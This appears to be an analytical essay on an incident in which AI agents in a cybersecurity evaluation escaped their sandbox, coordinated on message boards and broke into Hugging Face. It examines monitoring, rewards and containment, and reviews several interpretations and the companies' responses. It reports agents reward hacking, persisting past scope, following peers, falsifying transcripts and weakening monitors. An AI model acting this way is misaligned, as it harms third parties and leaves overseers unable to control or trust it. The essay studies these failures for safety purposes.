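Permissions were clearly too broad in one respect, because many workloads shared a single credential for the service. In May, agents used that credential to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. A separate, restricted account for each run would probably have prevented that. It would have helped less in July, when the access needed to install software was enough to leave a message. Lampson had warned about this kind of unplanned channel.

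Live monitoring has the best evidence behind it, but that evidence comes from OpenAI, the source most likely to present it favourably. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work. It did not use them on these evaluations, so *q* was zero for those monitors. OpenAI says that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. However, it tuned its monitoring with hindsight, using the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this incident, so this result is weak evidence of how the system would perform in the next one.

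Even so, the claim is believable because the agents were so explicit. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" while discussing whether to go on. The harm went unnoticed mainly because no monitor was reading such sentences. A reviewer would have needed little skill to recognise it. The reports differ on how far a monitor could trust the record of the agents' actions. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always in small tests, but OpenAI says no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

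It is fairly safe to infer that a page to the security team would have exposed the problem earlier. Given what happened after the alert of 27 June, a page would not have been enough by itself to prevent the break-in, which would also have depended on what the person on call did.

### Rewards and objectives

The July evaluation's score could hardly have caused the break-in, since the agents were wrong about how it worked. Earlier training is a more likely cause. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that this kind of probing became more common as the run went on.

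These findings show that training rewarded the behaviour, but not how much this contributed to the July break-in, because nobody has trained the same model without those rewards and given it the same tasks. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". METR's investigation did not cover training, so there is no independent check.

A reward for stopping honestly might have removed some of the pressure to cheat. If admitting failure scores 0 and successful cheating scores 1, then on an impossible task any chance of success gives cheating the higher expected score. If correctly reporting a broken task scored 0.3, cheating would have the higher expected score only if it worked more than 30 per cent of the time. But a grader that could not tell a broken task from a hard one would also give a model 0.3 for abandoning a task it had a 25 per cent chance of solving, which is more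 than the 0.25 it could expect from trying. It can be hard to tell whether a flaw in a program is exploitable, so this reward would be awkward to apply in ExploitGym.

Different objectives would have prevented the attack almost by definition, so this is the least informative counterfactual. A more useful question is how many agents would have needed different objectives. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. They often wrote that the attack was out of scope, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused, but this made little difference to the outcome because any agent that found a way in could share it with the rest.

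One agent could have exposed the attack by alerting a person. METR found between three and six agents that considered doing so, but none tried. Some did not see a way to reach anyone, so a clearly marked channel might have helped. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of raising the alarm, there would have been about a 99.8 per cent chance that at least one did. But copies of one model that read the same messages do not act independently, as in Christiano's example of ten identical copies who hear the same persuasive argument.

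In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products. Their tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym then fell, by a factor of more than 100 in the best case. This simple change is neither training nor containment, and its large effect suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the setting. A large group of agents could still get out. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the first way out, so that about 20 are expected to succeed. Cutting that chance to one in 100,000 still leaves about an 18 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and if it can tell the others, they can get out too.

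### Four readings of the incident

Security practitioners mostly see the break-in as a failure to take precautions. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises missed warning signs and gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. The shared credential, the absent monitors and the decision to let a run continue support this reading.

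Its weakness is that it takes the agents' behaviour as given. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. A software test that cannot succeed usually just fails, but these agents organised hundreds of others to work on the problem. A security team could reasonably ask the colleagues who train the models to stop producing systems that do this.

According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the AI safety community sees a crisis for alignment that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Some of OpenAI's measurements are consistent with this view. In the training run OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

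However, the agents in the July break-in were very bad at hiding. METR found that they often reasoned about evading automated checks, but rarely and weakly about evading people. Kapoor and Narayanan think recent incidents support their expectation that dangerous behaviour will become visible while systems are still far from causing serious harm. That is a fair reading of the July break-in, but it is less reassuring about later models, because OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

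Kapoor and Narayanan describe these incidents as primarily a security problem. They think known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that additional money would probably do more good in control than in alignment. But they reject the view that companies only need to apply 30-year-old security methods, and say that controlling AI agents is still an unsolved problem. They want more research, better tools and changes in how companies are run, along with legal liability for what agents do.

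Their claim about spending is easier to assess with some arithmetic. The number of break-ins is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If agents make 1,000 attempts and 1 per cent succeed, there are ten break-ins, and halving either number leaves five. Control is the better investment if halving the success rate costs less than halving the number of attempts. That seems plausible for 2026, when companies had not yet applied precautions they already knew about.

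An alignment researcher could answer that the number of attempts and their chance of success are linked, because training that makes agents more persistent and more willing to cooperate increases both, as the second escape in July suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Research into better controls will not help much if companies leave known ones switched off, which is presumably why Kapoor and Narayanan put so much weight on standards for how companies govern themselves.

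In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, an October 2026 column in The Korea Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu blames the way developers train their models. He argues that reinforcement learning pushes models towards narrow measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores, and that each new measure may add an ability while distorting the model's behaviour elsewhere. He presents this mechanism as a suspicion that nobody can yet confirm. He compares the result to a car with an impressive engine whose steering and brakes don't work. He sees no compelling evidence that better-trained and better-monitored models would escape human control. He recommends simpler measures, and applications that each do one kind of work.

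The first half of Acemoglu's diagnosis fits OpenAI's findings well, since training did reward agents for getting results by forbidden means. His remedy fits less well, because ExploitGym already had a simple measure and a narrow task. OpenAI checked only whether an agent had the right flag, and a simple measure is often easier to satisfy by the wrong means. A model built only for cybersecurity would have had the same skills in the same sandbox, and perhaps less general knowledge of what its testers would object to. Acemoglu could reply that a specialised model would at least not carry these habits into other work, which would be a real gain for most customers.

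### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI identified four patterns in the agents' behaviour and responded with both security and training measures. Its reports list the measures below, but matching them to the patterns is partly inference.

| Pattern | Security measures | Training measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Stricter network isolation and monitoring of reasoning | Graders that assess how a model completed a task |
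| Persistence on impossible tasks | Rules for pausing a run after a severe alert | Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |
| Unauthorised communication | Stronger sandboxes and restricted shared services | More training and tests with several agents |
| Adopting other agents' goals | Isolation that keeps such messages from arriving | Practice in distrusting unauthorised instructions |

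The security measures are easier to check, because a tester can try to escape a sandbox and see whether the attempt succeeds. OpenAI says it is using its own models to run such tests more often. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the added safety monitoring increases computing costs during development by 20 per cent.

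The new rule for responders may matter as much as the monitors. When responders are paged about a severe alert, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff needed a reason to stop the run. The change raises *s* in the formula. It will also stop some harmless experiments, and how much this disrupts work depends on how many false alarms the monitors raise.

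The training measures will take longer to judge, since penalising the shortcuts that a grader detects may favour the ones it misses. OpenAI does not claim to have removed the underlying tendency to seek high scores. It also took steps that were neither security fixes nor alignment fixes. It locked away the research model, stopped training its derivatives, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

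The Next Web reports that Anthropic audited 141,006 of its own evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure, which led it to disclose that its own agents had broken out too. Acemoglu's column quotes Anthropic as attributing this to "recklessness" in pursuit of a task. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, Anthropic said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations, which is a security measure, and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, which affects training.

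In September, OpenAI proposed that safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under this proposal, a good sandbox would not excuse bad training, or the reverse. The same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 20 October, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened monitoring during internal coding work. OpenAI said it was making monitoring harder to disable but did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" for the behaviour.
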